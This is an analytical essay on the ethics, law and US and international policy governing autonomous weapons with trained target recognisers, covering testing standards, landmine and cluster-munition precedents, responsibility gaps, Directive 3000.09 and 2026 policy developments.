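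The office that issued the manual has since shrunk sharply. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that a 2025 reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites the GAO review, says authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 90 programmes also came off the office's oversight list. Some had ended or merged with others, so not every removal meant less scrutiny. But officials told the GAO that the staff cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", which a decision to raise a weapon's grade needs to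 take into account.

Policy may not suit frequent updates either. An earlier GAO review looked at whether testers joined projects early, tested repeatedly during development and kept asking for users' views. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that these practices were largely missing from the policies governing most weapons spending, though the policies for software and urgent projects were somewhat better. The Defense Department fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

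Some of the rules are also easy to set aside. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements unless they are in statute. The article is mainly about generative AI, and it treats testing such systems once and deploying them for ever as obsolete. That point applies equally to a recogniser that an army retrains every week. If only department policy set the evidence required for each stage, an impatient leadership could presumably waive that requirement too.

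KJZZ reports that in the GAO's October survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines on responsible AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. A team that looks properly for risks will usually find some, so the second finding is less worrying than it sounds.

Outsiders can now check less of this for themselves. On 30 July 2026, the test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a picture of American weaknesses. That concern is plausible, but the withdrawal leaves the public with little besides the department's word that a weapon performs well enough to justify its authority.

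### Better than what?

Even excellent test results do not establish what level of performance is good enough. Requiring perfection would rule out human soldiers too, and testing could not verify it, because a million trials without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of about three in a million.

Human Rights Watch claimed in 2012 that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the standards of humanitarian law, as Cherry and Johnson (2021) recount in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. No set of trials could easily satisfy this position, because it concerns not only errors but also judgements, such as proportionality, that a count of false selections does not measure. Cherry and Johnson, American officers who teach international law, reply that even a weapon unable to recognise civilians could be lawful where there are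 none, such as on the high seas or in an uninhabited desert. Their reply makes a single pass mark for every place hard to defend.

Others would compare the machine with people. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, quoted by Cherry and Johnson, wrote of proportionality that "it is inappropriate to ask more of machines than the humans" for whom the law was designed. The Pentagon's guidebook recommends using human performance as a baseline but cautions that suitable standards may not exist.

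A machine can be more accurate than the average soldier and still do more harm, because it makes so many more decisions. A soldier who sees 100 civilian objects and wrongly selects 2% of them makes two false selections. The recogniser in the example has half that error rate but sees 9,900 civilian objects, so it makes 99. A low average error rate can also hide a dangerous pattern, such as misidentifying every ambulance of a certain model.

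The third candidate benchmark is the best available alternative. American targeting procedure already works somewhat like this. Cherry and Johnson describe staff comparing an autonomous weapon with everything else the force could use, including the civilian harm they expect from each. The recogniser working alone fails this benchmark because it makes 99 false selections, while the same recogniser with a careful reviewer makes about 20. It would fail even if an average soldier did worse than either. Waiting for a better view may be another alternative.

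An army partly controls its alternatives. If it stops training reviewers and buys only self-targeting drones, those drones may become the best option it has. Cherry and Johnson would let a weapon assess which precautions are feasible, provided that the commander is "reasonably certain" it can do so, but they do not say what evidence that certainty requires. Completing 3,000 trials without a failure somewhere else probably shouldn't be enough.

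The most useful benchmark is still the best alternative available to the army, because that comparison shows whether using the machine would reduce harm. An army that uses this benchmark should count the reviewers it could have trained as well as those it has. It should also cap the total number of false engagements and report results for ambulances and other protected objects separately, so that a good average cannot hide poor results for them.

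## Does using a trained recogniser change what is permissible?

A weapon with a trained recogniser easily looks acceptable when compared with a landmine. In *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk, Luckey (2025) argued that nobody gains the "moral high ground" by refusing to use AI if the result is a mine that treats a school bus like Russian armour. Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous drones, submarines and aircraft, so he profits if governments agree with him. His financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

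### The argument from continuity

Luckey said that for thousands of years people have been building weapons that separate the design of the tool from the moment of violence. His examples included pit traps, anti-ship mines, radar-seeking missiles, the Aegis system and the automatic guns on warships. In his view, critics who want to prevent such weapons are decades too late. He made a similar point on American television, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*: "It's a question between smart weapons and dumb weapons."

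Some philosophers agree. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls his distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". The US government has made a more practical version of the case in Geneva. Its definitions cover both old and new weapons, and in 2018 it argued that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate and so reduce harm to civilians.

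Put together, the argument has three premises.

1. Armed forces may use at least some weapons that strike whatever meets a sensor rule.
2. A trained recogniser can make that rule fit lawful targets more closely.
3. If an army uses two weapons in the same way, and they differ only in that one attacks fewer wrong things, that one is at least as acceptable as the other.

It follows that a weapon with a good recogniser is at least as acceptable as the fixed trigger it replaces. This argument is hard to fault, but its conclusion is modest. It is a good reason to accept a weapon that replaces a ship's anti-missile gun, but may not be a good reason to accept one that replaces a mine. The third premise also assumes that the army uses the new weapon in the same way as the old one, which it may not.

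Luckey wants people to ask whether each use of an AI weapon is ethical and whether somebody is taking responsibility for it. He does not claim that every AI weapon is acceptable.

### Why the landmine is a weak precedent

States have restricted automatic mines for more than a century. A 1907 treaty on contact mines at sea required an anchored mine to become harmless if it broke loose, and an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it lost control of it.

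States began by restricting land mines. Amended Protocol II, added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1996, requires armies to keep most anti-personnel mines in a marked area that soldiers monitor and that is fenced or similarly protected to keep civilians out. Mines that destroy and deactivate themselves are exempt. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must do both. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Better recognition would help a mine's user comply with the protocol's general ban on indiscriminate use, but the mine would still need a fence or a time limit.

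Most states decided that these restrictions were not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves or recognise their targets, so even a mine that could always tell a soldier from a child would be illegal for members. The United States had wanted to keep self-destructing anti-personnel mines that guarded its anti-tank mines, but the other negotiators refused, and the United States never joined. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention.

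But Luckey's example is an anti-vehicle mine, which the Ottawa Convention allows. The boundary between anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines depends on the target profile and is less firm than it sounds. Article 36 describes a typical anti-personnel mine as one that responds to more than 10 kg and a typical anti-vehicle mine as one that responds to more than 150 kg. It also cites research at Loughborough University that found a skipping child can quite easily press down with more than 150 kg. Claims of better discrimination date back to at least 2003, when a Russian paper for the Geneva talks said that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuses that could classify an object with a probability above 0.95.

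An anti-vehicle mine can be a legal weapon and still be unlawful to lay on a road that school buses use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. If that is right, the mine in Luckey's comparison is probably unlawful wherever buses are common. Where an army has really closed the road, there are few buses for a recogniser to save. The recogniser would help most on roads where a bus is unlikely but possible. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the comparison suggests.

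The best treaty precedent for Luckey is the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Cluster munitions scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and the text that the UK Government publishes forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition if it has all of five features, which *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), on Britain's official legislation website, reproduces:

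- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
- submunitions that can each detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each one
- an electronic self-deactivating feature in each one

Here, states did count it in a weapon's favour that its sensor finds its own target, but they also limited the number of explosives and how long they stay active. The number alone disqualifies the American CBU-105 bomb, which releases 40 explosives with their own sensors. The exemption also does not require the sensor to tell military objects from civilian ones. Article 36 quotes a legal commentary on two permitted artillery shells, SMArt 155 and BONUS, whose submunitions look for the heat and shape of armoured vehicles. The commentary could not say what analysis anyone had done of how many civilian objects fit the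 same profile.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines. This doesn't mean that the department thinks mines are worse, since other policies cover them, but it makes the mine an awkward precedent for American officials to cite. Read literally, the exclusion would also exempt a mine with a trained recogniser from the directive's special reviews, even though a drone with the same software might have to go through them.

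The other weapons on Luckey's list are better precedents because armed forces use them openly and few states want to ban them. According to the ICRC, however, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor. These weapons' record supports adding a recogniser to a weapon used within those limits, but it provides little evidence about a weapon that searches for lorries around a town.

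### Can the commander predict what it will attack?

A commander who lays an anti-vehicle mine knows that any sufficiently heavy vehicle will set it off, but one who launches a weapon with a trained recogniser may not know what the recogniser will misclassify as a tank. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if nobody can understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". It is especially worried about machine learning that can change how a weapon behaves after an attack has begun.

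The best reply is that a frozen recogniser does not change in use, so testers can measure its error rate and a commander can plan with that figure. Artillery officers already plan this way. They cannot predict where each shell will land, but they know roughly how widely the shells will spread.

The comparison with artillery is only partly right. Shells scatter around the point the gunners aimed at in much the same pattern in any country, but a recogniser's measured error rate is a reliable guide only in places that resemble its test sites. This difference is a good reason to restrict where armies use these weapons, but a weak reason to ban all of them.

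In an outline for regulation written for Article 36, Moyes (2019) suggests prohibiting some weapons that are too complex to control. One of his examples is a weapon whose target profile comes from machine learning, so that commanders do not know which characteristics it responds to. Read literally, this would cover almost every trained recogniser, frozen or not. Article 36's reason is that such software might wrongly select things that look nothing like a target to a person.

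But Article 36 accepts that a commander need not know the exact sensor values that trigger a weapon, as long as he or she understands what it will attack in practice, including by mistake. Most pilots could not explain exactly how a heat-seeking missile processes its signals, but they know that flares may distract it. A thoroughly tested recogniser might therefore meet this standard, while a poorly tested mine might not.

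Knowing how a weapon works helps a commander use it in unfamiliar places. In an example from the ICRC, a commander who knows that a bomb follows a laser can predict that smoke may interfere with it. A commander using a trained recogniser has to rely on a list of known mistakes, which is probably incomplete, so the weapon is harder to use lawfully somewhere new.

### Who is responsible for a false engagement?

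The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions that most accounts share for holding a person responsible for an outcome, such as a death: the person's action helped to cause it, the person could know and consider the possible consequences, and the person was free to act otherwise.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the second condition. If neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict a machine's behaviour, even in principle, neither is responsible for it. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

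Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous weapon that does something people would normally call a war crime, and considered three candidates for the blame.

- **The designers** built the weapon to make its own choices, so it seems unfair to blame them when it does.
- **The commander** ordered its use but did not choose this attack and could not control it.
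- **The machine** made the choice, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires somebody who can fairly answer for each death. If nobody can answer for the deaths that an autonomous weapon causes, using one is unethical.

A soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, but people still blame the army because it was obvious that somebody might. Blame depends on whether the soldier could foresee that risk, even if the particular victim was unforeseeable. Similarly, if a commander knows that a frozen recogniser wrongly attacks 1% of civilian vehicles and sends it over a road with 300 of them, three false engagements are likely, and the commander is responsible for taking that risk. If nobody tested the recogniser, whoever approved it is responsible for the lack of testing.

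Matthias's argument is therefore much stronger for a weapon that keeps learning in use than for one with a frozen recogniser. Sparrow's argument seems to need a machine that chooses for its own reasons, and software that gives an image a score of 0.94 is not obviously choosing in that sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that critics' idea of even the more advanced machine is incoherent, because they suppose that it makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them.

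Some gap in responsibility may remain. A careful army could test a recogniser properly, use it cautiously and still hit an ambulance of a type that nobody had thought to include. But this can also happen without trained software. In 2003, a Patriot battery whose computer used hand-written criteria shot down a British Tornado, and investigators found no negligence.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general who signed one would have a strong incentive to ask about test results. However, if the general took every reasonable precaution, punishing him or her would be unfair, even if it satisfied the demand for a culprit, and Sparrow requires somebody who can *justly* answer for the deaths.

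*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Whether it is a problem depends partly on what the victims need. According to *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the subject, a gap can make it hard for people to obtain compensation, an apology or an explanation. A government can pay compensation and apologise without finding a culprit, but an attack is harder to explain when it involves a trained recogniser rather than a mine. An army can tell a bereaved family that the bus was heavy enough to set off the mine, but it may never find out why a recogniser mistook the bus for a military lorry.

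### Better recognition may lead to more attacks

Armies may also respond to a more selective weapon by using it in more places. Suppose an army has mines that any heavy vehicle will set off, so it lays them only on closed tracks. In a year, one civilian vehicle strays onto a track and hits a mine. The army then buys mines that wrongly attack only 1% of civilian vehicles, and it trusts them enough to lay them along an open road that 1,000 civilian vehicles use in a year. The new mines are 100 times less likely to attack a civilian vehicle that encounters them, but they attack about ten in the year, ten times as many as the old mines did.

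Article 36 expects something similar from software that looks for signs of protection, such as the red cross on an ambulance. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian when there is doubt, but if commanders come to rely on the software, people may in effect have to prove to it that they are civilians. Article 36 therefore suggests that commanders leave such software out of their estimates of civilian harm and treat any lives it saves as a bonus.

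Luckey would reply that refusing technology that could produce better results is irresponsible. He has a point, because extra attacks with selective weapons are not always worse for civilians. An army that uses ten small munitions instead of shelling a whole district makes more separate attacks but may kill far fewer people. An army can also buy the better mine and still leave it on the closed track.

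There is little evidence about which response is more likely. The ICRC reports growing military interest in using autonomous weapons against more types of target and in more situations, but it does not isolate the effect of better recognition. The risk is serious enough that an army should justify each new setting separately, even when the recogniser has improved.

### Do the limits matter more than the technology?

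A third position is that how a weapon recognises its targets matters less than how broad its target profile is, how large an area it covers and how long it stays active. The ICRC does not require AI in its definition of an autonomous weapon, and it calls mines that people or vehicles set off "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

Article 36 reaches a similar view but divides weapons differently. With an ordinary shell, a person decides where and when to apply force. With a mine, a homing missile or a self-targeting drone, a person decides *what* to apply force to, and sensors determine where and when. Anything else that matches the target profile is at risk wherever and whenever the weapon is searching.

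| Weapon | What might match by mistake | Area | How long it looks for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Buses, tractors, perhaps a jumping child | One spot on a road | Possibly years |
| Ship's gun, automatic mode | Friendly aircraft flying low and fast | A few kilometres around the ship | As long as the crew leaves it on |
| BONUS artillery shell | Vehicles of similar heat and shape | About 200 metres across | Seconds |
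| Drone with a frozen recogniser for tanks | Look-alikes that testers may have missed | Several square kilometres | Minutes to hours |
| Drone with a frozen recogniser for lorries | All of these, plus civilian lorries | Several square kilometres | Minutes to hours |

The last two drones could run the same software, and the main difference between them is that civilians drive lorries. The ICRC similarly warns about weapons that search for utility trucks taken over by soldiers, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones. The mine's worst feature is that it can stay active for years. A recogniser would limit this, because its software stops when the battery runs out, but a battery-powered fuse would do the same for a simple mine.

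Mine law is also a useful precedent for when a commander has to judge an attack. The ICRC notes that several rules in Amended Protocol II apply when a soldier lays a mine, not when somebody steps on it. By analogy, it argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates the weapon, so it expects users to judge every possible strike in advance. This is far easier with a shell that searches for a few seconds than with a drone that searches for hours.

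Governments disagree about whether simple weapons belong in the discussion of autonomous weapons. In 2018, France and Germany told the Geneva expert group that it should discuss only fully autonomous weapons, which they said did not exist yet. Switzerland argued that a weapon could be simple in design but highly autonomous in how it selects and attacks targets.

The third position is the most convincing of the three, but it is less neutral about technology than it first appears. The ICRC and Article 36 both want users to understand the target profile, and both object to profiles that can change in use. A trained recogniser makes the first requirement harder to meet, and one that keeps learning in use fails the second. A frozen recogniser can therefore be acceptable for ten minutes in an empty desert, where there is little it could mistake for a target. In a town, a commander would need far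 more evidence about it than about a simpler sensor with known weaknesses.

### Does the dignity objection also condemn the mine?

Some critics object to machines that select people as targets, even if the machines never make a mistake. Article 36 argues that such a weapon reduces a person to a few data points and then kills whatever produced them. On this view, the wrong is in how the person is killed, so it applies to soldiers as well as civilians. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow develops a related argument that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants.

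This objection clearly applies to the anti-personnel mine, which reduces a person to a pressure of 10 kg. Article 36 accepts this conclusion, and Moyes supports a ban on every weapon that uses sensors to identify people as targets. The Ottawa Convention bans the mine for its members, but the ICRC attributes that ban to the mine's indiscriminate effects. The convention therefore shows that states can agree to ban a weapon triggered by people, but not that they accept the argument from dignity.

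If the objection applies to mines, it may also apply to other accepted weapons. Gunners who shell a trench 20 km away know the soldiers in it only by their coordinates. A defender of the objection could reply that a person still decided to attack that trench at that moment, whereas nobody decides to attack the particular person who steps on a mine. This difference is real, but it probably matters little to the soldiers in the trench.

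Tank crews are a harder case. Article 36 says its argument concerns profiles meant to identify people, not every weapon that kills them. A drone that recognises tanks may kill a crew of four without detecting them, and it is not obvious why this shows them more respect than detecting them would. The best answer is probably that the attack is aimed at the tank and the threat it poses, but a soldier with a rocket launcher also poses a threat.

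Using a trained recogniser introduces a possible wrong, because software that analyses images might sort people by sex, age or race, which a mine's pressure plate cannot do. This might happen because somebody designed the software to do it or because the training examples were biased. Article 36 points out that the law of war does not explicitly forbid using such traits to identify combatants in wars between states. It also cites a 2012 New York Times report that American officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. An aide to the president reportedly called this account a "wild oversimplification". Somebody might use a similar rule to choose targets as well as to count the dead.

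The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. The ICRC warns that using weapons, particularly large numbers of them, that can't recognise such soldiers could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Recognising surrender is also difficult in practice because states don't agree on the signal. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A mine can't spare someone who surrenders, so a weapon with a recogniser that sometimes detected surrender and held fire would be an improvement, but no gain in accuracy would answer the objection from dignity.

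That objection also extends beyond autonomous weapons. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) invoke human dignity in calling on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules are in place. If the wrong is reducing a person to data, human approval of the result does not fully remove it. The objection then applies to Israel's Lavender program as well as to a self-targeting drone, and to a lesser degree to an analyst who picks targets by hand from a table of phone records.

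## Which rules decide how much authority a weapon may have?

No treaty yet limits how much of a strike decision a state may hand to a machine. The law of war applies to every attack, but each state decides which weapons can comply with it and how to check them. Most practical limits therefore come from national policy. One of the most detailed published policies is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09.

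### The two reviews

The US Department of Defense's directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to have realistic testing, a legal review and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Many autonomous weapons also need a *senior review* at two points, and three of the department's highest officials must approve the weapon each time.

The first review comes before formal development, when researchers may already have built prototypes but the weapon has not yet become a regular procurement project. The reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. They have to verify that:

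- the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force
- the weapon will finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or else break off or ask an operator for input
- the way it selects targets, together with the plans for using it, takes account of the risk to everything that is not a target
- its safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features make failures less likely and less harmful
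- there are plans to test it in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures
- there are plans to keep any AI in line with the department's ethical principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

The second review comes before fielding, the point at which troops can use the weapon in operations. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the officials look for results instead of plans. Testers must have assessed how the weapon performs against a realistic enemy, and lawyers must have finished their review. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. There must also be a system for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

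The directive does not set a maximum error rate. The standard of testing has to match the harm that an unintended engagement could do, and the reviewers judge whether it does. Under the directive's definition of "failure", minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. One reviewer could insist on 3,000 error-free trials and another could accept 300, and both could claim to be following the directive.

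### Which weapons are exempt?

Four groups of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that select only objects and defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that select only objects and defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

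A drone that follows a lorry its operator has marked is therefore exempt. If engineers add a mode in which the drone picks its own lorries, it needs both reviews, even if troops expect to use that mode rarely. A supervised gun that defends a ship against missiles is exempt, but a supervised sentry gun that selects intruders is not, because its targets are people.

The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use the weapon. A commander who wants to use or modify an exempt weapon for something else needs specific approval first.

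Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explained in War on the Rocks in 2025 that defensive weapons are exempt because the ordinary reviews already ensure they are safe enough. The Patriot's record in 2003 is a reason to doubt this. An aircraft presumably counts as an object under the directive even when it has a crew, so the exemption would cover a supervised battery in automatic mode, like the one that killed an American pilot.

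Later versions of an approved weapon need a new review if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. Retraining a recogniser always changes the algorithm, but the directive does not specify how large a change must be to require a new review. Three senior officials could hardly review weekly updates, but if they reviewed none, troops might eventually be using a recogniser quite unlike the one the officials had approved. The directive separately requires tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work, and these tests are probably the more useful safeguard for frequent updates.

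In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to announce it. But a waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the weapon still needs ordinary testing and legal review.

It is hard to know how strict the procedure is in practice. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a department official said he could not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed a review, project managers avoided designs that would need one, or the department held reviews in secret.

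It is also unclear who first decides whether a weapon needs review. Procurement rules are supposed to require a written record whenever officials decide a weapon is exempt. A working group of staff from across the department can advise, but only if a military service or agency asks.

### Does American policy require a human in the loop?

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often say it does. Horowitz points out that the phrase does not appear in the directive, and that the drafters left it out on purpose. The directive also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Some people in the Pentagon had believed it did, which was one reason for rewriting it.

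The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" allows people to exercise that judgement well before the attack. Horowitz imagines a future air-to-air missile that nobody can contact after launch. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot fires the missile, which then switches on its seeker, uses trained software to look for an aircraft and attacks it. Horowitz considers the two human decisions sufficient, as they are for existing radar-guided missiles.

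Horowitz goes further in his next example, in which an uncrewed jet sent to attack enemy bombers launches missiles at any it identifies. Its software has passed the department's tests, and the commander who sent it remains responsible for what it does. An autonomous tank would be harder to justify because it could meet so many kinds of target. Horowitz therefore expects it to have closer supervision and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to accept on a "cleaner" battlefield.

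On this reading, the requirement for human judgement rules out little by itself, because somebody always authorises a mission. Most of the protection has to come from the tests, the legal review and the officials' view of what is "appropriate". Horowitz would probably accept this, since he describes the directive as a collection of requirements that every weapon should meet anyway. The human judgement requirement is still much weaker than what most people would understand by "a human in the loop".

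A laboratory can build and try out an autonomous weapon without senior review, because the directive's first such review comes after this early work. Horowitz says that the directive does not regulate research, prototypes or experiments at all, which is slightly overstated because it applies to the design and testing of weapons.

### What changed in American policy in 2026?

In April 2026, the US armed forces revised their doctrine for choosing targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy in June and reported, in an article NDTV carried, that a new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current practice, in which a person initiates the action. It also states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

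If the "actions" are attacks, a human veto would replace human approval. But targeting also includes collecting and comparing intelligence, which software can start without directly endangering anyone. The quoted sentences do not specify which steps "actions" refers to, and outsiders cannot read the rest of the doctrine.

The doctrine also requires caution about relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. Its chapter about the future does not authorise any weapon, so the doctrine is better evidence of what American planners expect than of what troops may do now.

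A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, but the directive does not require the department to use AI this way.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI and national security, on 5 June 2026. It gives the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and calls for a review of the directive every year after that. The updated directive is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command.

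The memorandum criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Read strictly, this definition would be a problem for Horowitz's missile, which nobody can correct after launch, but "as needed" easily allows a looser reading. The memorandum does not mention human judgement over the use of force.

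The 90 days ended on 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one. It could have issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may stay secret.

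The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027 under a memo of 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational testing, as National Law Review reports. Making one organisation responsible for both fielding these weapons quickly and testing them would weaken an important check, unless outside testers kept the power to object. The proposal may not become law, because support for the new command in Congress is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

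### Limits from a supplier and from Congress

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to use its contract with the Pentagon to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. It argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded in February and March with what *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) calls "unprecedented coercive actions". An unsigned article on PureSource News reports that the administration cancelled the company's federal contracts on the grounds that it was a supply-chain risk, and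 that Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits. NSPM-11 has since required agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out. A contract is also a fragile safeguard, because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that does not set the same limit.

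Congress could set a firmer limit by putting it into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite or waive on its own unless the law allowed it. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. As Liang describes them, the provisions would also require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an attack
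- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection

The first three requirements may be stricter than the directive. Read literally, they would rule out a munition that nobody can contact after launch, although a programmed time limit might count as a way to end an attack under the final wording. The records would help investigators determine whether a person or a program chose a target, which was the main uncertainty after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

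The bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The bill would rely on the department's test office to check that weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

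The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It orders an update of the directive that considers many of the same issues. Liang considers it uncertain whether the Senate provisions will become law. They largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. If they fail this time, Reed will be well placed to support them in the next Congress, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that he is in line to chair the Senate committee after the Democrats won both chambers in November.

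### Britain and China

Britain's policy uses broader language than the American directive. In its 2022 paper on defence AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their life cycle. Because the life cycle includes design and testing, this involvement need not come at the moment of attack. A ship's gun in automatic mode could satisfy the policy, much as it satisfies the American requirement for human judgement.

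China has proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of the unacceptable kind: the weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five. If all five are necessary, a drone that picks its own targets would fall outside the category if it had a working stop command. China could then support a ban on unacceptable weapons and still develop most kinds of autonomous weapon.

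At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Britain asked for a new mandate that can "command broad support", and China asked for one that every member can accept, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither country called for a binding treaty in its remarks.

### What did states agree in September 2026?

The expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "elements of an instrument", which are non-binding building blocks for a possible agreement. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, summarised them for the preparatory meeting. The elements require human judgement and control to ensure that states comply with the law, and describe how people are to exercise it. States should also be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what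 effects to expect in different circumstances.

The group's draft of December 2025 was more specific. It proposed prohibiting the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the GGE on LAWS listed ways in which states should provide it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
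- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during use
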